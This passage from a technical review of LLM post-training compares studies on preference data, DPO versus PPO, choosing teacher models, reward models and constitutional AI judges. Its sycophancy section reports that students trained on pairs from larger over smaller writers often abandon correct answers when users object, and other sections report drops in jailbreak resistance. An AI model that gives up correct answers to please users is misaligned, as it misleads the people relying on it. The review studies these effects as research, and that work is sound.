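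The main test used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a Llama 3.1 model that the Allen Institute for AI had already put through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the institute's recipe for the next stage, many strong models answer each prompt and GPT-4o scores the answers. Geng and colleagues instead had one small model write all the chosen answers and an even smaller model from the same family write all the rejected ones. They used no judge and assumed the larger model's answer was better.

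| Preference data | Average of 11 benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None (student after SFT) | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Strong models, judged by GPT-4o | 63.0 | 32.8 |

Qwen 2.5 3B scores 57.5 on the same benchmarks, about the same as the student before preference training, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B scores 45.8. Training on chosen answers from either model still raised the student's average. The GPT-4o labels in the original recipe cost about $10,000, and writing the small models' answers took about 6% of the computing power. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best pairs, its labels matched the size rule 80.5% of the time, and the resulting student did no better on average (62.9).

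The student had already learned from strong teachers, because its SFT data included answers from people and from GPT-4o. The experiment shows only that the later preference stage can work without them.

### Why the difference can be enough

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple model that sorts points into two classes. They treat each model as a direction in a space with many dimensions. Its accuracy is $1-\arccos(\alpha)/\pi$, where $\alpha$ is the cosine of its angle to the ideal direction $\theta^*$. A student with 80% accuracy has $\alpha_0=0.81$, and two teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy have $\alpha_c=0.59$ and $\alpha_r=0.31$.

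Copying the better teacher would pull the student towards a worse direction than its own. Training it to prefer that teacher's labels to the weaker one's moves it, on average, along the difference between the teachers' directions. The difference has a component of 0.59 − 0.31 = 0.28 along the ideal direction. This is positive although both teachers are worse than the student. The difference also contains the teachers' errors, so the student improves if

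$$\kappa=(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\;e_c-e_r\rangle>0$$

where each $e$ is the part of a model's direction that is perpendicular to $\theta^*$, in other words its error. The first term is the useful signal, about 0.10 in this example, and it shrinks as the student gets better. The second does harm only when the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's own error. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so this rarely happens. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with these accuracies would improve the student.

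The proof assumes that errors point in random directions. Language models from one family share training data and tendencies, so their errors may well not be random.

Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from all the pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. The students improved as the difference in score between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then levelled off. Two pairings, in which the 72-billion-parameter model's answers were chosen over those of the 32- and 14-billion-parameter models, made the student worse. During training the student became less likely to produce either answer. Geng and colleagues suspect this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the student's own.

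The Allen Institute has since used the method to train its next open model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on that model, reports that replacing the old writers with better ones did not improve the preference data. Judged pairs became more useful once the developers also considered the difference between the two answers in each pair, and combining them with unjudged pairs worked better than using either kind alone. In the unjudged pairs for the 7-billion-parameter model, the preferred answer came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. Olmo 3 therefore adopted the rule of preferring the larger model's answer, but did not test whether a weak writer is good enough.

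### Is it the difference or the better answer?

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen answers matters most and that the rejected answers have little influence. They started from the same Tülu student. For each of 41,633 prompts, they collected five answers and ranked them with a reward model. When the rejected answer was always the worst of the five, using a better chosen answer raised the student's length-controlled win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen answer was always the best, changing the rejected answer moved the win rate only between 33.6% and 36.5%.

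Improving the chosen answer also widens the difference, so this comparison alone can't separate the two effects. A further experiment separated them more cleanly. The scores in the table come from the reward model, and higher (less negative) scores are better.

| Average score of chosen answers | Difference from rejected answers | Student's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
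| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

Better chosen answers added 8.7 points when the difference between chosen and rejected answers stayed at about 3.5. Increasing that difference while keeping the chosen answers identical added 1.4 points in one case and 0.8 in the other.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Pan and colleagues still doubled the student's win rate from 12.7% when they trained it on their poorest chosen answers paired with even worse ones, as delta learning would predict. Geng and colleagues also found that the quality of the chosen answers matters while the model writing them is clearly weaker than the student. Once the writer was about as strong as the student, that quality made little difference to their 11-benchmark average.

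Much of the remaining disagreement may come from the choice of benchmark. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, training on the best chosen answers instead of the poorest raised the win rate by 10.7 points, but accuracy on grade-school mathematics by only 1.1 and compliance with precise instructions by 0.9. An average over many benchmarks would hide most of that effect. In Geng and colleagues' table, the three weak datasets differ by 4 points in average score but by 20 on AlpacaEval.

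The experiments also differed in what they varied. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) distinguishes a difference in ability between two writers from a difference in quality between the two answers in a pair. Geng and colleagues changed the writers, while Pan and colleagues selected individual answers by score. A reward model that picks the best of five answers may favour the same qualities as the AlpacaEval evaluator, which would exaggerate how much the quality of the chosen answers matters.

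A real disagreement remains over whether the chosen answers set a ceiling. Pan and colleagues argue that they do, but their own formula for the student that minimizes the DPO loss doesn't require one:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected answers. If $\beta=1$ and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the student ends up imitating the chosen answers exactly. But developers commonly set $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1. Suppose 60% of the chosen answers and 40% of the rejected ones mention a source, and the student does so half the time before training. With $\beta=0.1$, the student's odds of mentioning a source at the optimum are multiplied by $(1.5/0.667)^{10}$, or about 3,300. Training normally stops long before the student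 reaches this optimum, but it still pushes the student toward mentioning sources more often than the chosen answers do, just as it did with the bold headings.

### Differences the developer didn't intend

The same arithmetic applies to anything that one writer does more often than the other, whether or not it makes an answer better. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how easily such a habit gives away the label. If a share $p_c$ of the chosen writer's answers and $p_r$ of the rejected writer's answers have some feature, then a classifier that looks only at that feature picks the chosen answer with accuracy

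$$\text{Acc}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

For example, if the model that writes the chosen answers uses bullet points in 80% of them, and the model that writes the rejected answers uses them in 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen answer 75% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't change this. When a judge chooses between answers from many models, answers from a model that often uses bullet points are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so bullet points predict the choice less well.

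In these experiments, training on answer pairs written by many models and labeled by a judge raised a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 student's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Datasets built from a single pair of writers lowered the average by 0.14 points. Six other students, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all improved when trained on the judged data, but three of them got worse when trained on pairs that marked Qwen3 4B's answer as better than Qwen3 0.6B's. Using more writers without a judge recovered part of the loss for most students.

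This is hard to reconcile with Geng and colleagues' results for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which did as well when trained on weak, unjudged pairs (55.0) as on the original judged data (54.8). Model size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because Curci and colleagues' students included two models of similar size, Mistral 7B and the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23. The two studies also differed in the pairs they used and in the students' earlier training, and no experiment has yet separated these explanations.

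The size rule also has weaknesses when answers are either right or wrong. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), both answers were wrong in most pairs. In the reasoning pairs where only one answer was correct, the larger model had written it about two thirds of the time. Training on pairs from one family of search models lowered a Qwen3 8B student's score by 1.3 points.

Unintended differences can affect alignment more directly. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) measures how often a model answers a factual question correctly and then abandons the answer when the user objects. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 did this 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers in the unjudged pairs, did this 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones.

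Blank and colleagues then retrained the SFT model on different parts of the data. Training on the unjudged pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the student learned to prefer the smaller model's answers, the rate fell to 0.6%. Training on the judged pairs, whose answers came from a pool of 23 models, raised the rate less than half as much as training on the full dataset. SFT on the chosen answers also raised it less than half as much.

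They also trained 15 students on different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so the correlation can't fully separate the effect of the writers' sycophancy from that of their difference in size. The effect is still striking because the data contained no examples of the behaviour. Users corrected a fact in only 11 conversations, and those corrections were reasonable.

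Geng and colleagues' safety tests support the same conclusion. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 57.6 for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), while the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 71.1. After learning to prefer the 3B model's answers over the 1.5B model's, the student's resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original GPT-4o-judged data also lowered it, to 79.1, so the prompts shared by the datasets probably caused part of the drop. Still, the 3B and 1.5B pair produced the lowest overall safety score of the four datasets, despite producing the best average on the 11 benchmarks.

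### Larger writers can make worse SFT teachers

SFT has no rejected answer, so the student copies one writer's habits directly. A larger writer is not always better. *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 writers by having each answer the same 100,000 prompts and training five base models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on the answers. The students trained on Gemma 2 9B's answers usually beat those trained on Gemma 2 27B's. Llama 3.1 70B was a better writer than Llama 3.1 405B, and Qwen2.5 7B was better than Qwen2.5 32B. The paper calls this the larger models' paradox.

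A separate test, with another set of 100,000 prompts and a 4-billion-parameter student called Llama 3.1 Minitron, included GPT-4:

| Writer | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.2 | 13.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.1 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 13.9 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.5 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.6 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.6 | 4.8 |

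GPT-4 came last, although it was the best writer in many of Sharma and colleagues' comparisons. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's shorter answers appealed less to the evaluators. But GPT-4 also came last on the length-corrected measure, so if that correction works as intended, length can be only part of the explanation. The largest Qwen2.5 model came first on AlpacaEval, so the table doesn't show that smaller models write better answers in general.

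Xu and colleagues explain the paradox by compatibility. A difficult textbook may be excellent and still teach a young child very little. To predict which writer would suit a student, they combined the average reward-model score of a writer's answers, $r$, with the loss $L$ that the untrained student has on those answers:

$$\text{CAR}=\frac{r}{1+\beta L}$$

A high loss means that the student assigns the text a low probability. This $\beta$ is separate from the one in DPO and controls how heavily the measure penalizes unfamiliar text; Xu and colleagues set it to 3. If one writer's answers score 10 with a loss of 1.0 and another's score 9 with a loss of 0.8, the values are 2.50 and 2.65, so the second writer ranks higher despite its lower-quality answers.

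The measure ranked the writers well, with an average correlation of 0.889 with their actual order. But the best reward model reached 0.871 without any information about the student, so quality predicted most of the ranking and compatibility added a little. Most of that gain came from one student, Qwen2.5 3B. For Llama 3.2 3B, the reward model alone was slightly better.

### Matching the writer to the student

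Newer work confirms that the strongest writer is often not the best one, although nearly all of it measures reasoning rather than alignment. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), writers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than QwQ-32B did. DeepSeek-R1 was frequently a poor match for a 3-billion-parameter student, and a 4-billion-parameter writer could be too weak for a 14-billion-parameter one. Writers from unrelated model families often produced worse students, but neither size nor family was a reliable way to choose a writer.

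Wrong answers can't explain the whole pattern. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) compared 30 writers across six students and six tasks and found that the strongest writer was sometimes not the best even when every answer was correct. Choosing among correct answers by how hard they seemed for the student to learn worked better than choosing by the writer's strength or the question's difficulty. Most of these students had 3 or 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may learn more easily from unfamiliar answers.

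Measuring fit also takes less computation than it used to. Some earlier methods needed complete solutions from every candidate writer. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) uses only the beginning of each answer and picks the writer whose opening tokens have the lowest average loss under the pretrained student.

Familiarity is a less reliable guide to choosing a teacher in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text itself and doesn't have to imitate unfamiliar answers. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared three candidate teachers for each of three small students and found that the teacher closest to the student was not necessarily the most effective. How well a selection rule worked also depended on how long the student trained.

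## How much do the base model, the data and the training method account for?

In a small experiment by Sharma and colleagues, switching the base model changed the student's win rate nine times as much as switching the source of the training answers. That ratio can't be applied to other cases, because it depends on which models and datasets the researchers compared and on whether they measured the student's final score or its improvement.

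### Two students swap their training data

Llama 7B had gained little from GPT-4's feedback. Perhaps its answers were too poor to make informative preference pairs, or perhaps the model itself couldn't improve much through DPO. To find out, Sharma and colleagues trained Llama 7B on Mistral 7B's pairs and Mistral 7B on Llama 7B's. Each pair also held one of the answer writer's replies, so the swap changed only the student's half. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates, with standard errors in brackets:

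| Student | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0 (1.76) | 47.6 (1.76) |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5 (1.64) | 71.1 (1.60) |

The rows average 46.3 and 69.8, so the base model's main effect is 23.5 points. The columns average 56.75 and 59.35, which gives the source of the answers an effect of 2.6 points. Both students gain the same 2.6 points from Mistral's answers, so the two factors don't interact. In a table with four cells, each factor's sum of squares is its main effect squared, and the base model's share of the variation is

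$$\frac{23.5^2}{23.5^2+2.6^2}=\frac{552.25}{559.01}\approx 99\%$$

The effect of the source may be due to chance, since its standard error is 1.7 points if the errors are independent. The absence of an interaction is also less certain than it looks, because the interaction estimate has a standard error of 3.4 points and a true interaction of 5 points could easily have gone undetected.

Sharma and colleagues take the result as a sign that the base model limits what a student can learn from preferences. They hypothesize that how much DPO improves a model's writing depends on the representations the model formed in pretraining.

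The 99% figure applies only to these two base models and two sources. If the two students had been 3 points apart instead of 23.5, the same 2.6-point difference between sources would have made up 43% of the variation. The table also can't show how much the teacher matters, because all four cells used the same teachers. GPT-3.5 wrote the other half of the pairs, and GPT-4 judged them.

### Final scores and improvements

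A larger grid shows how much the answer depends on the measure. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, trained eight students of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five public preference datasets, using the same DPO settings throughout. All eight had already been through SFT. The researchers averaged each student's scores on 14 benchmarks, mostly of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. These are the improvements over the SFT model, in points:

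| Dataset | Average improvement | Range over the eight students |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 3.1 | 1.3 to 4.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.3 |
| ORPO | 1.2 | −0.9 to 2.4 |
| HelpSteer | 0.5 | −0.4 to 1.7 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 0.4 | −1.4 to 2.0 |

The paper doesn't calculate shares of the variation, but its published scores are enough to do so:

| Measure | Student | Dataset | Interaction and noise |
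|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 97.5% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Improvement over SFT | 28.2% | 53.3% | 18.5% |

Both rows describe the same 40 training runs, and the datasets' effect in points is identical in both. Subtracting the SFT scores removes only the large differences between the students before preference training. Final scores are the relevant ones for a developer who is still choosing a base model, because they depend almost entirely on that choice. Once the model is chosen, the dataset explains about half of the remaining variation in how much preference training helps.

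The better dataset also differed between students. Llama 3.1 8B gained 2.0 points with ORPO and 1.3 with UltraFeedback, while the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 lost 0.9 points with ORPO and gained 2.9 with UltraFeedback. Each combination has only one result, so it's impossible to tell how much of this is noise. The shared settings may also have suited some datasets better than others.

The 53% is the share due to everything that differs between the datasets, not just the teacher. GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's ratings and people supplied HelpSteer's, but the two datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and size.

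### What does "data" include?

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) varied the preference data, the training algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts in turn, and found that the data mattered most. The student was Tülu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 that had already been through SFT. The models and datasets are now old, but few studies have varied so many parts of the process on one student.

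The table gives the student's scores before preference training, its scores after DPO on the best dataset (UltraFeedback), and the range over all 14 sets of preference pairs:

| Skill | Before | UltraFeedback | Range over 14 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 69.3 | 54.7–69.3 |
| Instruction-following | 44.2 | 52.8 | 43.4–52.8 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 50.9 | 46.0–50.9 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 45.9 | 37.7–46.6 |
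| Safety | 91.8 | 91.9 | 58.1–93.1 |
| Factual knowledge | 55.4 | 55.3 | 54.7–55.7 |
| Average | 56.8 | 61.0 | 51.5–61.0 |

Preference data changed how the student behaved far more than what it knew. In the largest change, two datasets from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers vote on chatbots' answers, cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 and 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers preferred more toxic answers. The score also measures whether a model refuses malicious requests, so the volunteers may instead have disliked refusals. Either way, their preferences differed from those of the people who designed the safety tests. More pairs didn't necessarily help. HelpSteer's 9,270 pairs produced almost the same average score (58.0) as the 158,530 pairs in Anthropic's dialogue dataset (58.1).

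Ivison and colleagues also applied their recipe to the newer Llama 3 8B, with the same SFT data. After DPO on UltraFeedback, its average score was 3.1 points higher than that of the older student, Llama 2 13B. It scored 9.7 points higher in coding and 5.3 points higher in reasoning, but 2.4 points lower in instruction-following, so a better base model doesn't always follow instructions better after the same training. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, the base model changed the instruction-following win rate by more than 20 points. The two results don't contradict each other, because Llama 3 8B is smaller than Llama 2 13B and the papers used different benchmarks.

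### The teacher's part of the data

The 14 sets had averages as much as 9.5 points apart, but only part of that gap can come from the teacher. Ivison and colleagues' tables contain several narrower comparisons that help to estimate how large that part is:

- **Who labels the pairs.** With human labels from a dataset called AlpacaFarm, the student averaged 56.2. With the same dataset's GPT-4 labels it averaged 56.9, although there were about twice as many of them.
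- **What the judge rates.** GPT-4 had given UltraFeedback's answers an overall score as well as separate scores for aspects such as helpfulness. Choosing the better answer by the overall score produced an average of 60.3, and choosing it by the mean of the separate scores produced 61.0.
- **Who writes the answers.** Ivison and colleagues divided the models that had written UltraFeedback's answers into strong, middling and weak groups, and took 10,000 prompts for each group. The students averaged 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5.

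Each of these changes moved the average by less than a point, which could be noise, and the strongest writers didn't produce the best student. The choice of prompts seemed to matter a little more. Students trained on prompts from different sources averaged between 56.7 and 58.9, though the sets varied in size from 811 to 20,939 pairs.

Ivison and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's labels matter more than the strength of the models that wrote the answers. Their evidence is indirect, because GPT-4 judged all three groups' answers and the comparison doesn't show what would have happened with a different judge. Within each group, the chosen answer was the one GPT-4 scored highest, and the rejected one was a random lower-scoring answer. Even the weak writers' pairs therefore differed in quality, which is all that Geng and colleagues' delta learning requires. The comparison also doesn't apply to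 SFT, where the student copies the writer directly.

An average over skills can also hide a change that matters for alignment. Training on AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 labels instead of its human labels raised the instruction-following score by 1.8 points but lowered the safety score by 1.2.

### Checking the labels

Some of the variation between datasets may come from faulty labels. Djuhera and colleagues scored the answers in all five of their datasets with an independent reward model based on Llama 3 8B. In four of the datasets, the chosen answer scored higher than the rejected one in only 70–80% of pairs. The scores matched the labels more often for code pairs, perhaps because broken code is easier to recognize than a slightly worse explanation.

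This doesn't mean 20–30% of the labels are wrong, because the reward model makes mistakes too. A second reward model led to similar conclusions, but two reward models can share a bias. Many of the disagreements may also be over answers of nearly equal quality. In HelpSteer, most pairs had a score difference close to zero, and reversing the label on such a pair does little harm.

The researchers then built a new dataset, UltraMix, from the other five. They kept only pairs with a clearly written prompt and a chosen answer that the reward model also preferred, and dropped those whose chosen answers scored lowest. Trained on these 170,000 pairs, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 54.2, barely above the 54.0 it reached with all of TuluDPO. The filter had removed too many examples of following instructions. Adding 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code and 3,000 on instruction-following raised the average to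 56.0. The final mixture had 30% fewer pairs than TuluDPO, and the eight students scored 1.1 to 2.5 points higher when trained on it.

Filtering a dataset with a model in effect adds a second judge, so the filtering here was partly a choice of teacher, although most people would call it an improvement in the data. The reward model wrote no labels, but it determined which labels from GPT-4 and other judges the student would learn from.

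The choice of grading model can change which data a filter keeps. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) had two models grade the quality of prompts in the same samples of 30,000 examples from two large SFT datasets, Tulu and SmolTalk. Qwen2 72B graded far more prompts "excellent" than Llama 3.3 70B did, so a filter that keeps only "excellent" prompts would remove much less data with Qwen as the grader. The researchers chose Llama because its grades were more balanced. That's reasonable, since a filter needs grades that separate good prompts from bad ones, but balanced grades aren't necessarily correct.

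They used Llama's grades to select a smaller mixture, TuluTalk, and compared it with Tulu, SmolTalk and a third dataset, Orca. Llama 3.1 8B averaged between 47.7 and 51.6 on 14 benchmarks, depending on the dataset, and the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 averaged between 32.4 and 35.9. The base model therefore accounted for about 15 points and the dataset for at most 4. The four datasets ranked in the same order for both models, so a developer could have used the small model to choose data for the larger one. TuluTalk came first, but it led SmolTalk by only 0.2 points with Llama and 0.4 with SmolLM2.

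### Combining human and AI judges

People can also correct the AI judge while it labels the data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs and used 26 million to train new reward models. They started with a small set of pairs that people had checked under a strict protocol. The annotators could use search engines and other models but had to make the final decision themselves. A group of language models then labeled more pairs, and the prompt for each new pair included similar human-labeled pairs.

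The researchers trained a reward model on the language models' labels and tested it on the human ones. For each human-labeled pair, they looked for up to $k$ similar unlabeled pairs to send to the language models:

$$k=\begin{cases}8 & \text{if } p\le 0.5\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p>0.5\end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the answer people preferred, and the brackets mean rounding up. For each pair the reward model gets wrong, the process brings in eight similar pairs. For pairs it gets right, the process brings in four if $p$ is 0.6 and one if $p$ is 0.9. The process therefore concentrates on the kinds of pair the reward model gets wrong, whereas more labels from an uncorrected judge would only repeat that judge's biases. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, reward models helped to filter the remaining tens of millions without further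 human work.

Liu and colleagues' new data raised their reward models' scores about as much as making the judge 13 times larger. A model built on Llama 3.2 3B and trained on the new data averaged 77.1 on seven benchmarks of judge accuracy, while their previous model, built on the larger Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 69.1. With the new data held fixed, going from Qwen3 0.6B to Qwen3 8B raised the average from 70.9 to 79.3. When they removed parts of the process, they found that the human annotation, the human examples in the prompts and the annotation protocol were all important. They credit the quality of the data as well as its quantity.

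These scores measure the judge's accuracy, and an accurate judge doesn't always produce a better student. Ivison and colleagues compared four reward models, with 13 or 70 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture of six datasets. They tested each one on RewardBench, used it to pick the best of 16 answers from the SFT model, and then trained a student with it:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best of 16 answers | Student after training |
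|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 |

The 13-billion-parameter reward model gained almost 19 points on RewardBench from the extra data, but its student's average score fell by 0.6. The larger UltraFeedback reward model raised the student's average by 0.6, mostly because accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 53% to 58%. As with the two PaLM 2 judges, a clear difference between reward models led to little difference between the students.

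### Different training methods with the same labels

Changing the training method while keeping the labels the same isolates the method's effect. Ivison and colleagues compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Unlike ordinary DPO, PPO is an online method: the student writes new answers during training, and a reward model scores them. For each of five datasets, DPO trained the student directly on the preference pairs, while PPO used a reward model trained on the same pairs.

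PPO scored higher on every dataset, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and by 0.7 on average. The difference was statistically significant, but the choice of algorithm accounts for only 3% of the variation in these ten averages, while the choice among the five datasets accounts for 96%. PPO takes much more computing power.

The average again combines gains and losses. Compared with DPO, PPO improved coding by 2.9 points and reasoning by 1.3, but lowered truthfulness by 2.5. It raised safety by 2.3 points on average, but nearly all of that gain came from one of the Chatbot Arena datasets, where DPO scored 67.3 and PPO 79.4. On three of the other four datasets, PPO was slightly less safe than DPO. PPO led by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, so a study that used only this benchmark would have found a much larger effect of the algorithm. With longer PPO training, AlpacaEval scores kept rising while scores on mathematics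 and following precise instructions fell.

PPO also lets the developer choose new prompts for the student to answer, without collecting more labels. With grade-school mathematics prompts and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on such problems rose from 46% to 62%. Mixing extra mathematics and coding prompts into the general set didn't help overall. With the 70-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model, the Llama 2 student's overall score fell by 0.4 points and the Llama 3 student's by 6.9, with the latter's reasoning score falling from 60.8 to 40.6. One bad run could explain the larger drop, but it is a reason not to assume that a recipe will carry over to a new base model.

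SFT and preference training can also produce similar scores when the teacher is the same. Sharma and colleagues found this with GPT-4, and in Pan and colleagues' comparison the two methods scored within 2 points of each other. Li found much larger gaps between training methods, but on mathematics problems with checkable answers.

The training method can determine how strongly a student picks up one of its teacher's habits, even if a benchmark average hardly changes. DPO had a much stronger effect than SFT on the use of bold headings in Geng and colleagues' test, and on sycophancy in Blank and colleagues' experiments.

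### The factors side by side

The table lists each effect and the range over which the study tested it. A larger number doesn't always mean a more important factor, because the measures differ and some studies compared much more varied options than others. Only the rows on labels and answer writers show the effect of changing a teacher and little else. A "no" in the last column means that the effect may include a change of teacher.

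| Factor | Range tested | Effect in points | Measure | Teacher held fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (Sharma and colleagues) | Llama 7B, Mistral 7B | 23.5 | AlpacaEval win rate | Yes |
| Source of the student's half of each pair (Sharma and colleagues) | Llama 7B, Mistral 7B | 2.6 | AlpacaEval win rate | Yes |
| Base model (Ivison and colleagues) | Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B | 3.1 | Average of 11 benchmarks | Yes |
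| Student (*When Data Is the Algorithm*) | Eight SFT models, 1B to 8B | 24.2 in final score, 2.6 in improvement | Average of 14 benchmarks | Only in preference training |
| SFT dataset (*Fixing It in Post*) | Four datasets | 3.5 to 3.9 | Average of 14 benchmarks | No |
| Preference dataset (*When Data Is the Algorithm*) | Five datasets | 2.7 | Average of 14 benchmarks | No |
| Preference dataset (Ivison and colleagues) | 14 sets of pairs | 9.5 | Average of 11 benchmarks | No |
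| Filtering and mixing (*When Data Is the Algorithm*) | TuluDPO, UltraMix | 1.1 to 2.5 | Average of 14 benchmarks | No, a reward model helped to select pairs |
| Source of the labels (Ivison and colleagues) | People, GPT-4 | 0.7 | Average of 11 benchmarks | No |
| Strength of the answer writers (Ivison and colleagues) | Three groups of models | 0.8 | Average of 11 benchmarks | Only the judge |
| Size of the reward model (Ivison and colleagues) | 13B, 70B | 0.6 | Average of 11 benchmarks | Only the labels |
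| Algorithm (Ivison and colleagues) | DPO, PPO | 0.7 | Average of 11 benchmarks | Yes |

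## Does the student take on the teacher's own values or the ones it was told to apply?

The student takes on some of both. The same teacher can produce very different training data under different written instructions, usually called a constitution, and the student changes accordingly. But no constitution settles every case, and where its principles are vague, missing or in conflict, the teacher's own leanings decide the label. A developer who changes teachers may therefore be changing the model, the instructions or both. The experiments below varied the model or the instructions, but none trained students under every combination of the two.

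### How a constitution enters the prompt

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, kept the original method of showing the judge one randomly drawn principle for each pair of replies and using the judge's probabilities as the label. The prompt contained a few solved examples, a conversation, the principle and the two replies, marked A and B. The researchers wrote four principles for each behaviour they wanted to discourage, such as a stated desire for power.

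When the judge applies one principle to each pair of replies, nobody has to rank the principles, because training averages over them. Suppose the judge gives the frank reply a probability of 0.9 under one principle, and the tactful reply a probability of 0.6 under another. Over many similar pairs, the frank reply's average label is (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65, so the student learns to be frank. The constitution doesn't rank frankness above tact, so this result depends on the judge being more confident about frankness, and another judge might have been more confident about tact.

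Other developers put the whole list of rules in the prompt, so the judge weighs them itself. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) uses a prompt that tells the judge to follow the rules where they apply and to choose at random where they don't. But the paper describes this prompt as relying on the model's learned knowledge of human preferences to fill gaps, and it uses a second version to discourage that.

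Examples in the prompt can steer a judge as well. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge that accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples in the prompt showed accepted answers, the judge's acceptance rate rose to 20–30 points above the rate for people. The judge's rate didn't fall when most of the examples showed rejections.

### Where the constitution doesn't decide

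*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) measures how often a set of principles leaves the choice to the judge. It distinguishes three cases. In a consensus, at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other. In a conflict, two principles favour different answers. In the melatonin example, "be helpful" might favour the reply that suggests trying the drug, while "refer to experts" favours the reply that recommends a doctor. In the third case, no principle favours either answer, so the constitution gives no guidance.

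For each pair of answers in two human-labeled safety datasets, GPT-4o judged which answer each of 21 principles favoured. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of the pairs. In the rest, they either agreed or favoured neither answer.

Buyl and colleagues also asked models which answer was better without showing them the principles. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against a consensus of the principles 9.3% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 15.6%, and the human annotators 28.9%. GPT-4o went against it only 0.65% of the time, but GPT-4o had also judged which answers the principles favored, so its figure mostly measures consistency with itself.

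A student doesn't necessarily learn its reward model's priorities either. A reward model trained on the human labels went against the consensus 21.8% of the time. Llama 3 8B did so 66.1% of the time before reinforcement learning with such reward models and 67.3% afterwards. Training barely changed how the student judged other models' answers, though these figures don't measure how it writes its own.

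Comparing two constitutions makes some gaps easy to see. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) compares a constitution based on public input with a standard one. Only the public version includes an instruction to prefer replies that are accessible to people with disabilities. A judge using the standard version might still prefer such replies, but only because of its own leanings.

### Changing the instructions but not the teacher

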